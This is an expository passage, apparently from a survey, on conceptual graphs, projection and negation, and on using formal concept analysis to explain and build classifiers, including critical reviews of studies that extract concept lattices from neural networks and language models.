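Finding a projection is NP-complete. This means a program can check a proposed mapping quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For example, suppose we ask whether a bank's records contain ten people who have all done business with one another. The question has ten person nodes and 45 relation nodes. With 1,000 people on record, there are 10^30 ways to assign the ten person nodes, and the program may not discover a wrong choice for one node until it reaches the last. Good programs discard most assignments early, but for some combinations of question and data, the running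 time still grows very rapidly as the question gets larger.

*Arc Consistency Projection* notes that the search takes only polynomial time when the graph to be mapped is a tree, which means that the question has no loops. For example, to find out whether someone has a guarantor who in turn has a guarantor who owns a home, the program can start at the far end and list all home owners, then everyone they guarantee, then everyone those people guarantee. It never has to revise a list, because in a tree the choice on one branch doesn't restrict the choice on another.

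When the answer is yes, the reader receives the finished mapping and only has to check it, which is easier than finding it. A "no" means that every possible mapping fails, and in general nobody knows a short proof of that. A system that approves loans by projection could show each successful applicant a small drawing of the mapping, but it would have nothing comparable for rejected applicants, who are more likely to ask for an explanation.

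### Rules and the derivation a user sees

Now suppose that the bank adds the rule that a person guaranteed by a home owner is eligible. Baget and Mugnier draw a rule as one graph in two colours, with white nodes for the condition and grey nodes for what the program may add. The white nodes here are a person, a home owner and "guaranteed by". The grey node is "eligible", a relation node with a single edge to the person. In logic, the rule is

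∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ HomeOwner(y) ∧ GuaranteedBy(x, y)) → Eligible(x))

A program applies the rule by projecting the white part into the stored facts and attaching a copy of the grey part at the matching place. A loan officer who asks whether Ann is eligible could see this derivation:

1. Stored fact: applicant Ann is guaranteed by home owner Bo.
2. Stored rule: a person guaranteed by a home owner is eligible.
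3. Match: the person in the rule is Ann, since every applicant is a person, and the home owner is Bo.
4. New fact: Ann is eligible.
5. Answer: yes, because the question maps to Ann and the new node.

The program may have applied many other rules before reaching the answer. In another example from Chein and colleagues, the question is whether anyone is the parent of both a boy and a girl. The program uses the rule that siblings have a common parent. It has also applied the rule that if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling. The answer doesn't depend on that step, so the explanation can omit it. The remaining steps still prove the conclusion, so this omission can't mislead anyone about it, as pruning a lattice can.

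Projection stays sound and complete when we add rules, provided that the program restores the normal form after each step, but the search may never end. Consider the rule that every guarantor has a guarantor. From the fact about Ann and Bo, the program adds an unnamed person who guarantees Bo, then another who guarantees that person, and so on. Deduction with rules is *semi-decidable*, meaning that a systematic search will eventually find a conclusion that follows, but may run forever if the conclusion doesn't follow. Baget and Mugnier identify a class of rules, those that add no new unnamed individuals, for which the search always ends. The eligibility rule is in this class because it only attaches a relation to a person who is already there. With such rules, deduction is again NP-complete as long as the number of edges per relation node has a fixed limit.

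This notation could seriously mislead a reader, because Baget and Mugnier use the same two-coloured drawings for rules and for *constraints*, and the colours alone don't show which one the program is using. A constraint is a condition that the stored facts must satisfy before the program may conclude anything. For example, a drawing might show an applicant in white and, in grey, a home owner who guarantees the applicant. As a constraint, it means that a file without such a guarantor is faulty, and the program draws no conclusions until somebody repairs it. As a rule, it lets the program add an unnamed home owner as guarantor for any applicant who lacks one. Together with the eligibility rule, this would make every applicant eligible.

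### Negation by nested boxes

Negation in a conceptual graph requires a negation box, the equivalent of Peirce's oval. Sowa uses the sentence "If a farmer owns a donkey, then he beats it" to show how two nested ovals express "if–then". The outer oval contains the farmer, the donkey and the owning, and the inner oval contains the beating. Read literally, the drawing means that there is no farmer who owns a donkey and does not beat it. In the conceptual graph, Sowa labels the outer box "If" and the inner box "Then", so the reader doesn't have to work through the double negation.

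The position of a node relative to the boxes changes the drawing's meaning. We express that every applicant has a guarantor by putting the applicant in the outer box and the guarantor in the inner one. If we move only the guarantor's node outside both boxes, the drawing means that one particular person guarantees every applicant.

Each negation box also reverses the direction of inference. Outside any negation, a reader can replace a type with a more general one, so "Ann is an applicant" implies that Ann is a person. Inside one negation, the replacement must be more specific. "No person has defaulted" implies that no applicant has defaulted, but the converse doesn't follow. Dau's *Background Knowledge in Concept Graphs* describes the general pattern, in which every inference rule that is valid inside an even number of negations has an opposite that is valid inside an odd number. To check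 a step, a reader therefore has to count the boxes around the part of the graph it changes.

A proof in such a system is a series of redrawings. We can follow one of Dau's to prove, from no premises at all, that if applicant Ann is guaranteed by home owner Bo, then some person is guaranteed by some person:

1. Draw two nested negation boxes with nothing in them, which is always allowed because they cancel out.
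2. Insert the graph about Ann and Bo in the outer box, since one may insert anything inside an odd number of negations.
3. Copy that graph into the inner box.
4. In the inner copy, which lies inside two negations, replace both people with "some person".

Every step is tiny, as Peirce wanted. But the reader has to know four rules and where each applies, whereas a single projection showed the same connection between the fact and the question.

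The extra work for the machine begins with logics much weaker than full first-order logic. Suppose the only negation allowed is the denial of single statements, such as that somebody owns a home. Eli guarantees Dee, and Fay guarantees Eli. Dee owns a home and Fay does not, but nobody has recorded whether Eli does. We want to know whether any home owner has a guarantor who doesn't own a home. If Eli owns a home, he and Fay are such a pair. If he doesn't, Dee and Eli are. The answer is yes either way, but proving it takes a separate mapping for each case. With twenty people like Eli, a program might have to consider over a million combinations of cases.

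Ben Mohamed, Leclère and Mugnier report that, in the corresponding problem with database queries, this limited kind of negation raises the difficulty from NP-complete to a class that most experts believe is harder. The reasoning also depends on what "not" means. If a missing record counts as a "no", Eli has no home and the question about him needs no separate cases. In *Simple Conceptual Graphs with Atomic Negation and Difference*, Leclère and Mugnier consider several meanings of negation and give sound and complete methods based on projection for all of them. A reader would need to know which meaning a system uses, since the same drawing can support different answers.

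Conceptual graphs with unrestricted nesting have the full power of first-order logic, so no program can decide in every case whether one statement follows from another. Projection alone is also no longer enough. Wermelinger points out in *Conceptual Graphs and First-Order Logic* that claiming first-order power requires an exact mapping between graphs and formulas, and that a proof system for the graphs should be sound and complete.

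There is little direct evidence on how much effort all this takes readers. Baget and Mugnier mention a project to model organisations and their emergency procedures, in which experts were meant to follow the reasoning step by step on their own models. The developers ruled out fully general conceptual graphs because they considered this diagrammatic logic "not at the expert level", and chose simple graphs with a few extensions. These experienced designers made the judgement without comparing readers, but the box-counting above makes it easy to understand.

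The extensions included another kind of nested graph, in which a box describes something without negating it. Chein and colleagues give the example of a picture that Eva made, whose node contains a graph of a boy holding a teddy bear. The boy is John, but John need not be holding a bear outside the picture. Someone used to Peirce's ovals would read the same nesting as a denial.

### Joining the graphs to concept lattices

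In the loan example, the bank declared that every home owner is a person. Wille proposed deriving such hierarchies from data by using the formal concepts of a context as the types in a conceptual graph. He called the result a *concept graph*. Concept graphs are part of a programme called *contextual logic*, which Dau traces to Kant's division of thinking into concepts, judgements and conclusions. Formal concept analysis supplies the concepts, concept graphs express judgements about them, and rules of inference lead from one judgement to another.

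In *Simple Concept Graphs*, Prediger (1998) worked this out for graphs without negation. She adds relations between objects to a formal context and calls the result a *relational context*. A concept graph is valid in this context if every named object belongs to the concept in its node and the linked objects stand in the stated relation. "Home owner: Bo" is valid only if Bo is among the objects of the home owner concept, which anyone can check in the table. Dau uses Wille's related *power context family*, which has one table for single objects, another for pairs, another for triples and so on. In the table for pairs, the row for Ann and Bo would have a cross under "guaranteed by".

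Projection is incomplete for these graphs. In one of Prediger's counterexamples, taken from *Hansel and Gretel*, a graph records that the witch, a woman, threatens Hansel, and separately that the witch is an adult. It follows that the witch, an adult, threatens Hansel. But the hierarchy in the example doesn't place "woman" below "adult", so no projection leads from the conclusion to the premises. Prediger extends the usual rules of inference rather than requiring a normal form. For instance, she allows "woman" to be replaced with "adult" when another node shows that the witch is an adult. She proves that her ten rules are sound and complete, but for a language in which every node names its objects. Our first question, about "some person", would need unnamed nodes, which she leaves for later work.

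Prediger also gives a second way to test what follows. From any concept graph, one can build a *standard model*, a relational context that contains exactly the information in the graph. For Ann and Bo it consists of this table and the single pair (Ann, Bo) under "guaranteed by":

| | Applicant | Home owner | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | × | | × |
| Bo | | × | × |

Another graph follows from the original exactly when it is valid in this model. "Person Ann is guaranteed by person Bo" passes, because the table has both crosses and the relation has the pair. (A blank here means only that nobody has stated the attribute, so it would be a mistake to read implications off this table.)

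Prediger considers the rules helpful for communicating about inferences and the standard model more convenient for programs. A system built on this advice would look up the answer in the table and then show the user a post-hoc explanation, a derivation it never used. This does less harm for a proof than for a neural network's decision, because any correct derivation shows that the conclusion follows, and completeness guarantees that a derivation exists whenever it does. But a user who wants to find a fault in the program needs to see the lookup.

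Dau builds on his own sound and complete calculus for concept graphs with negation, in which ovals called *cuts* serve the same purpose as Peirce's. He adds implications from a context as background knowledge and gives conditions under which the enlarged calculus stays complete. In one example, a table of Australian cities and states, every state capital that is an administrative centre with more than 300,000 inhabitants also has more than a million. With this implication as background knowledge, one can derive that Perth has more than a million inhabitants using only the population figure that it has more than 300,000. The conclusion is true, but the implication is only a coincidence of the table, like the rule about defaulting home owners in the loan table. In the calculus, it has the same standing as the statement that every applicant is a person.

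Other researchers have done the opposite and brought links into the lattice. *Relational concept analysis* turns links into attributes that refer to existing concepts. Suppose that, in the original loan table, A has guaranteed B's loan and C has guaranteed D's. B and D then both get a cross for "guaranteed by a home owner", so they form a concept, although they had nothing in common before. The lattice grows from eight concepts to eleven. New concepts can produce further attributes, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes, which happens at once here.

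*Graph-FCA* replaces the list of shared attributes with a small graph. In this example, one concept would consist of the pairs (B, A) and (D, C) and the most specific pattern that fits both, in which x is guaranteed by y, and y has a steady income and owns a home. Finding the pairs that fit a pattern requires solving the same matching problem as in projection.

### What plain triples can express

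In a knowledge graph of plain triples, the fact about Ann and Bo becomes three links: Ann is of type applicant, Bo is of type home owner, and "guaranteed by" leads from Ann to Bo. If we add the type hierarchy, we can answer our first question from this graph just as we did from the conceptual graph. Chein and colleagues observe that RDF, the web standard for triples, formally defines what follows from what but doesn't prescribe a procedure for reasoning on the graph itself. They also cite several proposals to use the same kind of mapping to reason over such languages.

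Triples become awkward when a relation has more than two participants. Suppose Bo guarantees Ann's loan up to 20,000 euros. A conceptual graph can use a single relation node with three edges, as Chein and colleagues do for "John gives a sweet to Eva". With triples, someone has to create a new entity for the guarantee and link it separately to Ann, to Bo and to the amount, a technique called *reification*. Nothing is lost logically, but a reader who wants to know what Bo promised has to find all the new entity's links.

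In *The GraphBRAIN Knowledge Graph Framework for XAI through Multistrategy Reasoning*, Ferilli, Bernasconi and Redavid criticise such scattering. They add that attributes of a relation, or several instances of one relation between the same two entities, may be "impossible or overly complex" to represent. For instance, if Bo guarantees two of Ann's loans, a second identical triple adds nothing to the first. Ferilli and colleagues are arguing for a rival format, the *labelled property graph*, in which links can have attributes. Reification handles both of their cases, but it adds nodes, and they too have to use it when a relation connects more than two entities.

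A deeper gap is that plain triples can't express negation, alternatives or general statements, such as that Ann has no guarantor, that either Bo or Cy guarantees her, or that every guarantor owns a home. A missing link may mean that there is no guarantee or that nobody has entered it. An ontology on top of the triples can add some general statements, like the one that implied Professor Mike has a PhD. Without any such statement, a path through the graph proves very little. A system might explain a decision with a path from Ann to her guarantor, to his district and to the high rate of defaults there. Even if every link is true, the path proves that she is ineligible only if a stored rule leads from those facts to that conclusion.

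### The premises

Even a faithful derivation does not show that its premises are true. If Bo sold his house last month and nobody updated the graph, the derivation of Ann's eligibility looks the same as before, and each step is still valid.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. If the bank's policy excludes applicants with a prior default, but the person who entered the rule forgot that exception, the program will prove that Ann is eligible even if she has defaulted. Only someone who already knows the policy can see what is missing. Mineau and colleagues describe a similar gap in a conceptual graph of instructions for descaling a coffee machine. The graph contains only the literal meaning of the text, which is enough for a human reader. A robot would also need a lot of background knowledge, including that no machine can be clean and dirty at the same time.

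The same applies when software fills the graph. Suppose Ann writes in a letter that her brother Bo, who hopes to buy a house, will guarantee the loan, and a language model reads the letter and stores Bo as a home owner. The derivation starts from that entry, so the officer can find the mistake only by going back to the letter.

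## Concept lattices extracted from trained models

A program can also fill in a formal context from a trained neural network, so nobody has to enter the facts by hand. Any network will yield a concept lattice this way, because every table has one. What we can learn about the network from the lattice depends on how the network's numbers were converted into crosses. Researchers using a single method have obtained some tables that agree with the network on over 99 per cent of inputs and others that agree on practically none.

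### From activations to crosses

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and turns it into a number of its own, its *activation*. To extract a lattice, researchers follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose the objects, usually inputs such as images, or the classes that the network sorts them into.
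2. Choose the attributes, such as neurons, features of the input, or directions in the space of activations.
3. Scale the numbers into crosses, usually with a threshold.
4. Build the lattice, or only the concepts and rules they need.
5. Compare the result with the model, typically by measuring fidelity.

Scaling can change the result completely. Suppose that two neurons have the activations 0.9 and 0.2 for an input x, and 0.8 and 0.7 for an input y. An input gets a cross for each neuron whose activation is above the threshold:

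| Threshold | Crosses for x | Crosses for y | In the lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | first neuron | both neurons | y lies below x |
| 0.75 | first neuron | first neuron | x and y share a point |
| 0.85 | first neuron | none | x lies below y |

At a threshold of 0.75, the two inputs are identical, and no later step can separate them. Their order at 0.85 is the reverse of their order at 0.5, although the network has not changed.

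The right threshold depends on how the network uses the activations. If its output depends only on the first neuron, x and y are nearly alike, and the diagram for 0.5 shows a difference that has no effect on the output. If the output depends only on the second neuron, the diagram for 0.75 omits the only difference that affects it.

### Twenty-four image classifiers

In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (2022, since revised), Hirth and Hanika work with a network's last hidden layer, just before the output. To score a class, the network multiplies each activation in this layer by a weight for that class and adds up the results. Hirth and Hanika therefore make two tables with one column per neuron. One has a row of activations for each image, and the other has a row of weights for each class. They then scale both tables with thresholds, turning each neuron into two attributes, one for values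 above the threshold and one for values at or below it, so a low value gets its own cross instead of a blank.

To measure fidelity, they assign each image to the class whose row is most similar and count how often this agrees with the network. They did this for 24 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 100,000 test images. Five of the networks show the range of results:

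| Network | Activation function | Fidelity before scaling | Fidelity after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Swish | 0.944 | 0.758 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Swish | 0.985 | 0.957 |

Hirth and Hanika cite a fidelity of 0.999 as evidence for their framework, but that figure is for the tables of real numbers, before scaling turns them into the crosses a lattice needs. High fidelity at that stage is not very surprising, because the tables contain the numbers from which the network computes its answer. Even so, it depends on the measure of similarity. When Hirth and Hanika compared the angles between rows instead of the distances, the fidelity for ResNet152V2 fell to 0.314.

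After scaling, twelve of the sixteen networks with ReLU neurons had a fidelity below 0.04. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so its activations are never negative and a threshold of zero can't usefully divide them into a high and a low group. In all 24 networks, every class still had a row of crosses that no other class shared. Hirth and Hanika conclude that a perfect classifier based on the crosses is possible in theory. They may be right, but rows can easily differ somewhere across more than a thousand neurons, and even the networks with zero fidelity had a unique row for every class.

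The method does much better on networks that suit the threshold. Hirth and Hanika trained small networks on Fruits-360, a set of images of 131 types of fruit and vegetables. With Tanh neurons, whose activations lie between −1 and 1, a threshold of zero split the values almost evenly, and average fidelity after scaling was between 94 and 98 per cent. With ReLU it was between 80 and 90 per cent. They then took five networks, four of them well-known larger designs, and gave each a last hidden layer of 16 Tanh neurons. Fidelity after scaling was between 96.4 and 99.7 per cent. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, agreed with the network in 88 to 99 per cent of cases when it used the crosses. In two of the five networks, scaling gave two fruits identical rows, as it did to x and y at 0.75. The fruits were a cherry and a plum in one network and two kinds of apple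 in the other.

So for these networks, the crosses preserve most of what the last layer contributes to the answer. But someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network can't add Tanh layers and retrain it, because the explanation would then describe a different network.

The crosses also refer to neurons, which mean nothing to a reader. To translate them, Hirth and Hanika searched for statistical links between the neurons and a list of colours, shapes and botanical families. One resulting rule is that a fruit is orange if three particular neurons are at or below the threshold. This rule has a confidence of about 0.54, whereas an implication needs 1. The lattices had more than 126,000 concepts even with 16 neurons, so Hirth and Hanika drew only the part around four similar fruits. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept. They did not compare the explanations with those of other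 methods or ask anyone to use them.

### Logic trees from a small network

Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, stays much closer to the network's arithmetic, but the network has to be tiny. Schmitt's example predicts whether a person will donate blood, using four attributes with values between 0 and 1: months since the last donation, number of donations, total volume donated, and months since the first donation.

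The network's inputs are *minterms* calculated from these values, one product for each combination of attributes and their negations. In a simpler example of Schmitt's, a person has values of 0.8 and 0.1 for two attributes. The minterm "first but not second" is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72, and the four minterms always add up to 1.

The network has one layer of ReLU neurons, each of which is either on or off for a given person. People with the same pattern of on and off belong to the same *cell*. Within a cell, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the minterms. Schmitt maps the weights to whole numbers and writes these in binary:

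| Minterm | Value for this person | Weight in the cell | Whole number | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither attribute | 0.18 | −8 | 0 | 00 |
| second only | 0.02 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| first only | 0.72 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| both attributes | 0.08 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Every binary 1 becomes a cross in a three-dimensional table of cells, minterms and binary places. An ordinary formal concept is a rectangle of crosses that can't be extended, if the rows and columns are suitably reordered. *Triadic concept analysis* extends this idea to three-dimensional boxes. In this example, the heaviest box contains "first only" and "second only" at both binary places, which are worth 2 + 1 = 3. Schmitt removes its crosses and looks for the next box, which contains only "both attributes" and is worth 2.

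Each box corresponds to a logical statement, which Schmitt draws as a tree of yes-or-no branches. The first box means "exactly one of the two attributes" and the next means "both". The person's score is 3 × (0.02 + 0.72) + 2 × 0.08 = 2.38. The whole-number weights in the table give the same sum.

Together, the trees therefore perform the network's calculation within a cell, apart from rounding. For the blood donors, Schmitt used seven binary places. Since the minterms add up to 1, rounding can shift a score by at most 1/256 of the distance between the smallest and the largest weight, so only people whose scores are very close to the decision threshold can get a different answer. The network, with five ReLU neurons and data on 356 people, was right in 74 per cent of cases, and so was the full set of concepts. Schmitt doesn't report how often the two gave a person the same answer. Equal accuracy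 alone would allow them to disagree on up to 52 per cent of people, but the limit on rounding makes wide disagreement unlikely.

This is the best evidence of faithfulness in any of these studies, though it covers only part of the process. A program has to run the network and check which neurons are on before it can tell which trees apply to a person. The trees don't explain why the person belongs to one cell and not another.

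A reader would also see only a selection of the trees. Schmitt picks out four concepts that cover 305 of the 356 people and are right in 70 to 72 per cent of the cases they cover. By Schmitt's measure, these four contain less than 15 per cent of the network's total weight. The simplest describes someone who gave blood recently, has given often and in large volume, and started not long ago. It is easy to understand and 70 per cent accurate, but it identifies only 9 per cent of the donors in its cells. We can calculate from these figures that about two-thirds of the people in those cells are not donors, so a rule that always answered "no" would be right about 67 per cent of the time.

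Schmitt finds some of the larger trees hard to interpret and analyses their branches separately. He recommends that a subject expert and a logic expert interpret the trees together, but no such experts tried it. The method can also only handle a small number of attributes, since a network with 20 would need more than a million minterms as inputs.

### Rules from outputs alone

*Model-Agnostic Explainability for Multi-Label Classification via Formal Concept Analysis* (Radja, Djouadi and Tabia, 2025) presents a method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It applies to classifiers that can give one input several labels, such as "mysql" and "python" for a programming question. To explain a prediction, the method runs the classifier on the 10 to 100 inputs most similar to the one in question. These neighbours are the objects of the formal context, and each attribute pairs a label with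 an input feature. A neighbour has a cross for "mysql and *database*" if it contains the word "database" and the classifier labels it "mysql".

Radja and colleagues use the concepts to derive *decisive attribute sets*. They define such a set as the smallest set of features that is enough for a label whatever the values of the other features. The table can't establish this, because the column for "mysql and *database*" is blank both for a neighbour that contains "database" but doesn't get the label and for a neighbour without the word. The column therefore can't reveal exceptions to the rule. The classifier must give an exception some other label for the table to show that it contains "database", and the method doesn't check for this.

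In a worked example with six inputs, the method names the feature a3 as decisive for the label c2. Three inputs have a3, but the classifier gives c2 to only one of those three. In a medical example, one decisive set for COVID has three symptoms. Another adds a dry cough and shortness of breath to the same three, so it can't be a smallest set.

Radja and colleagues tried the method on programming questions, restaurant reviews and aviation incident reports, using three standard classifiers. In one example, a classifier labelled 36 of a programming question's 50 nearest neighbours "mysql", and the method produced 17 decisive sets for that label. The most common, the word "sqlalchemy" (a database tool), covered nine neighbours. Others were "creating", "login", and the pair "position" and "can". These look like accidents of a small sample, much like the rule about defaulting home owners in the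 loan table. Radja and colleagues report each rule's coverage, which corresponds to its support, but not its confidence, which would show how often "sqlalchemy" occurs without the label.

They claim high local fidelity in the abstract but report no fidelity score. They measured the number of decisive sets, the share of features these contain, and the running time. They argue that their rules show how features work together, unlike the single-feature scores produced by the popular methods LIME and SHAP, but they ran neither method for comparison. They also did not test the rules on users. The lattice correctly records the classifier's outputs for the chosen neighbours and shows which features accompany which labels there. It contains no information about the model's internal states or what caused a prediction.

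### Directions in a language model

A language model represents each word or phrase as a long list of numbers, its *embedding*. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, an attribute such as "can fly" corresponds to a direction in the space of embeddings. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, adds a threshold to each direction to get a formal context. If **v** is the embedding of an object, **d** the direction of an attribute and τ its threshold, the object has the attribute when

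**v** · **d** ≥ τ

A direction can combine several neurons. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the input x from our first example scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.70, while y scores 1.04. With a threshold of 0.9, only y has the attribute. Each attribute divides the space in two, and a concept's objects lie on the high-scoring side for every attribute in the concept.

Xiong proves that a table made in this way always yields a concept lattice, and notes in the proof that this is a standard result once the crosses are fixed. The result would also hold for random directions, so the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from the experiments.

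The experiments use five groups of terms from WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. The groups are animals, plants, food, events and cognition, and each has between 1,009 and 7,704 objects. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong had the language model GPT-4o choose them and decide which objects have them. The experiments treat GPT-4o's table as correct, although nobody appears to have checked it against a reference work.

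For each attribute, Xiong calculated the direction that best separates the embeddings of objects with the attribute from those without it. The models were Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, with seven or eight billion parameters each. The crosses matched GPT-4o's with F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.83. A simpler method based on averages scored between 0.50 and 0.68, and random guessing between 0.45 and 0.50. Scores were higher for animals, plants and food than for events and cognition, where larger models helped most. This is good evidence that a simple calculation can recover many attributes from the embeddings. Implications drawn from these crosses would probably be less accurate than the crosses themselves, as they were for Yang and Lee.

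Xiong also tested whether the attribute scores can be used to tell when one term is a kind of another. The F1 scores were between 0.57 and 0.77, higher than the averaging method's in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain. Xiong writes that the method did better in all domains, but for Mistral on plants it scored 0.571 and the averaging method scored 0.605.

The evidence is weaker for the operations that make a lattice useful for reasoning. The most general concept below "horse" and "zebra" should contain only things that are both, but Xiong's top results for this pair are horse, pony, stallion, mare and foal, none of which is a zebra. The scoring formula may be the cause, because it takes the lower of the two scores for each attribute and so excludes stripes, which horses lack. By Xiong's definition, the combined concept should have all the attributes of both animals, including stripes.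 In a larger test with 200 pairs per subject, however, the method ranked the correct WordNet terms higher than the simpler methods did. It evidently captures some of the hierarchy, but that may be because related words have similar embeddings.

The lattice in this work describes the models' internal states. Xiong didn't compare it with anything the models wrote, and the study involved no human subjects. The experiments also don't show that a model uses these directions. A calculation can recover "can fly" from an embedding even if the model's answers depend on something else, just as one could probably guess many applicants' ages from the first names in a bank's files even if the bank ignored names. Xiong adopts a stricter formal definition, which requires that moving an embedding along the direction makes the attribute more likely and leaves unrelated attributes unchanged, but the experiments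 didn't test this.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Attributes could also come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Most features are zero for any given input, so it is natural to put a cross where a feature is active, and the table would be far less dense than Hirth and Hanika's.

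Researchers studying these features have begun to notice formal concept analysis. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) cites it and an earlier paper, *Interpreting the neural code with formal concept analysis*. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) is about the closely related question of whether the features form a hierarchy.

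Both papers also cite work by David Chanin and colleagues on *absorption*, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over its role. Absorption would distort a lattice badly. If the "animal" feature were inactive whenever the "dog" feature was active, dogs would have no cross for "animal", and the line diagram would place them outside the animals. This error would come from the autoencoder, and the model itself might still represent dogs as animals.

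### Matching answers and matching reasons

A lattice that reproduces a model's outputs may still give the wrong reasons for them, as in the example of the bank that decided by postcode. Hirth and Hanika tie the lattice's attributes to the network by analysing its own weights and activations, without an additional opaque model. They also validated the tables separately before and after scaling. But their test classifies an image by comparing rows of crosses, whereas the network adds up weighted activations, and the two procedures can produce the same classification for different reasons.

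Schmitt has a better answer, because the trees come directly from the weights and reproduce the sum. Radja and colleagues see an advantage in not needing access to the model's structure. This makes their method widely applicable, but it also means that their only evidence of why the model produces its outputs is the outputs themselves.

A more direct test would be to change a feature that appears important in the lattice. With a threshold of 0.5, x and y differ only in the second neuron. A researcher could lower that neuron's activation for y from 0.7 to 0.2 and run the rest of the network. If the output for y then matches the output for x, the difference mattered. If the output for y doesn't change, the lattice showed a distinction that the network didn't use in this case.

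None of the four studies includes such a test, but two suggest work that could lead to one. Xiong suggests steering a language model by moving its embeddings towards a combination of attributes, which would show whether the directions affect what the model does. Radja and colleagues leave for future work the search for the smallest changes to an input that alter a prediction. An easy first step with their programming questions would be to delete "sqlalchemy" from the nine neighbours for which that word alone was the decisive set, and check whether the classifier still labels them "mysql".

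## Classifiers built to reason through concept lattices

A lattice extracted from a trained model can misrepresent it, so it has to be checked against the model. The alternative is to build a classifier that uses the lattice to produce its output. In the simplest designs, rules taken from the lattice decide the class, so they are a faithful explanation by construction. Other designs use the lattice to arrange or train a neural network. The network's units then get their names from the lattice, but the information they carry depends on training.

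### Hypotheses for and against a class

The JSM method takes its initials from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who advised looking for the one circumstance that all instances of a phenomenon have in common. Viktor Finn turned this advice into a logical procedure in the late 1970s, and later work restated it in terms of formal concepts. Kwuida and Ignatov (2021), in *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, demonstrate it on a credit-scoring table. Eight applicants have a known class, + or −, and four are new:

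| Applicant | Gender | Age | Education | Salary | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | young | higher | high | + |
| 2 | woman | middle | special | high | + |
| 3 | woman | middle | higher | average | + |
| 4 | man | old | higher | high | + |
| 5 | man | young | higher | low | − |
| 6 | woman | middle | secondary | average | − |
| 7 | woman | old | special | average | − |
| 8 | man | old | secondary | low | − |
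| 9 | woman | young | special | high | ? |
| 10 | woman | old | higher | average | ? |
| 11 | man | middle | secondary | low | ? |
| 12 | man | old | secondary | high | ? |

The program builds one lattice from the + applicants and another from the − applicants. It then takes the attributes of each concept in the + lattice and checks whether any − applicant has all of them. Applicants 1, 2 and 4 share a high salary, which no − applicant has, so "high salary" becomes a *hypothesis* for +. Applicants 1, 3 and 4 share higher education, but so does applicant 5, and the program discards that set. It does the same for the − lattice with the signs reversed. If we drop every hypothesis that contains a smaller one, five remain:

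- for +: high salary
- for +: woman, middle-aged, higher education, average salary
- for −: secondary education
- for −: man, low salary
- for −: woman, old, special education, average salary

The method assigns a new applicant to a class if at least one hypothesis for that class fits and none for the other class does. Applicant 9 has a high salary and gets a +. Applicant 11 fits two hypotheses for − and gets a −. No hypothesis fits applicant 10, while applicant 12's high salary fits a hypothesis for + and secondary education fits one for −, so the method leaves both unclassified. Kwuida and Ignatov consider this useful in medicine and finance, where wrong decisions have serious consequences.

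The hypotheses are the program's only grounds for its answer. If we delete "high salary", applicant 9 loses her +. Applicant 11 would keep his − if we deleted "secondary education", because the hypothesis about men with low salaries still fits him. To rank the attributes in such cases, Kwuida and Ignatov add a post-hoc calculation of Shapley values, which use a formula from game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. Secondary education gets two-thirds of the credit for applicant 11's result, being a man and having a low salary get one-sixth each, and middle age gets nothing.

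Faults are also easy to see in rules this short. "Man" appears in the fourth hypothesis only because both − applicants with low salaries happen to be men, so a middle-aged man with higher education and a low salary is classified as −, while a woman of the same age, education and salary is left unclassified. Anyone checking the list for discrimination would see this at once. Two of the other hypotheses describe applicants 3 and 7 in full, so they fit only people who match those applicants in every column.

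Kwuida and Ignatov also separate birds from other animals, using 99 animals as examples. They get ten hypotheses, compared with 357 concepts in the data set's lattice. The only hypothesis for birds lists feathers, eggs, a backbone, breathing, two legs and a tail. Feathers alone would identify a bird, but a hypothesis has to include everything its examples share. An aardvark fits four of the nine hypotheses against being a bird. In their text, Kwuida and Ignatov give the largest Shapley value for the aardvark, −0.517, to having a backbone. Recalculating it from the hypotheses shows that it belongs to having four legs, which is a complete hypothesis by itself, so even specialists can make small mistakes when reading a summary of ten rules.

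There is much less evidence that these classifiers are accurate. The animal example has two test cases, a chicken and a worm, and the method classifies both correctly. A 2020 survey by Azibi, Meddouri and Maddouri, *Survey on Formal Concept Analysis Based Supervised Classification Techniques*, compares lattice-based classifiers by their design and theoretical running time but gives no accuracy figures. Kwuida and Ignatov write that applying the JSM method directly to large data sets is feasible only if the data have few attributes or the table is sparse.

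### Ten lattices for ten subjects

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Document Classification via Concept Lattices* (2022), Parakal and Kuznetsov sorted newsgroup messages into ten subjects. They described 1,000 documents by 96 keywords and built a separate lattice for each subject from 90 of its 100 documents. The lattices range from 185 concepts for food to 986 for technology, with 4,916 in total.

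Their simpler classifier compares a new document's keywords with those of each concept. A concept adds to its subject's score if the overlap is large enough, and it adds more if it covers many training documents. This classifier got 64 of the 100 test documents right. The full version uses a six-layer neural network to predict which concepts the document should be linked to. Each predicted link adds to the score of the concept's subject, but it adds less if documents on other subjects also contain the concept's keywords. This version got 74 right.

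Parakal and Kuznetsov report a marked improvement across all classes, but the F1 score for food fell from 0.95 to 0.75. They also didn't run an ordinary text classifier on the same documents, so we don't know how much accuracy they lost by using lattices.

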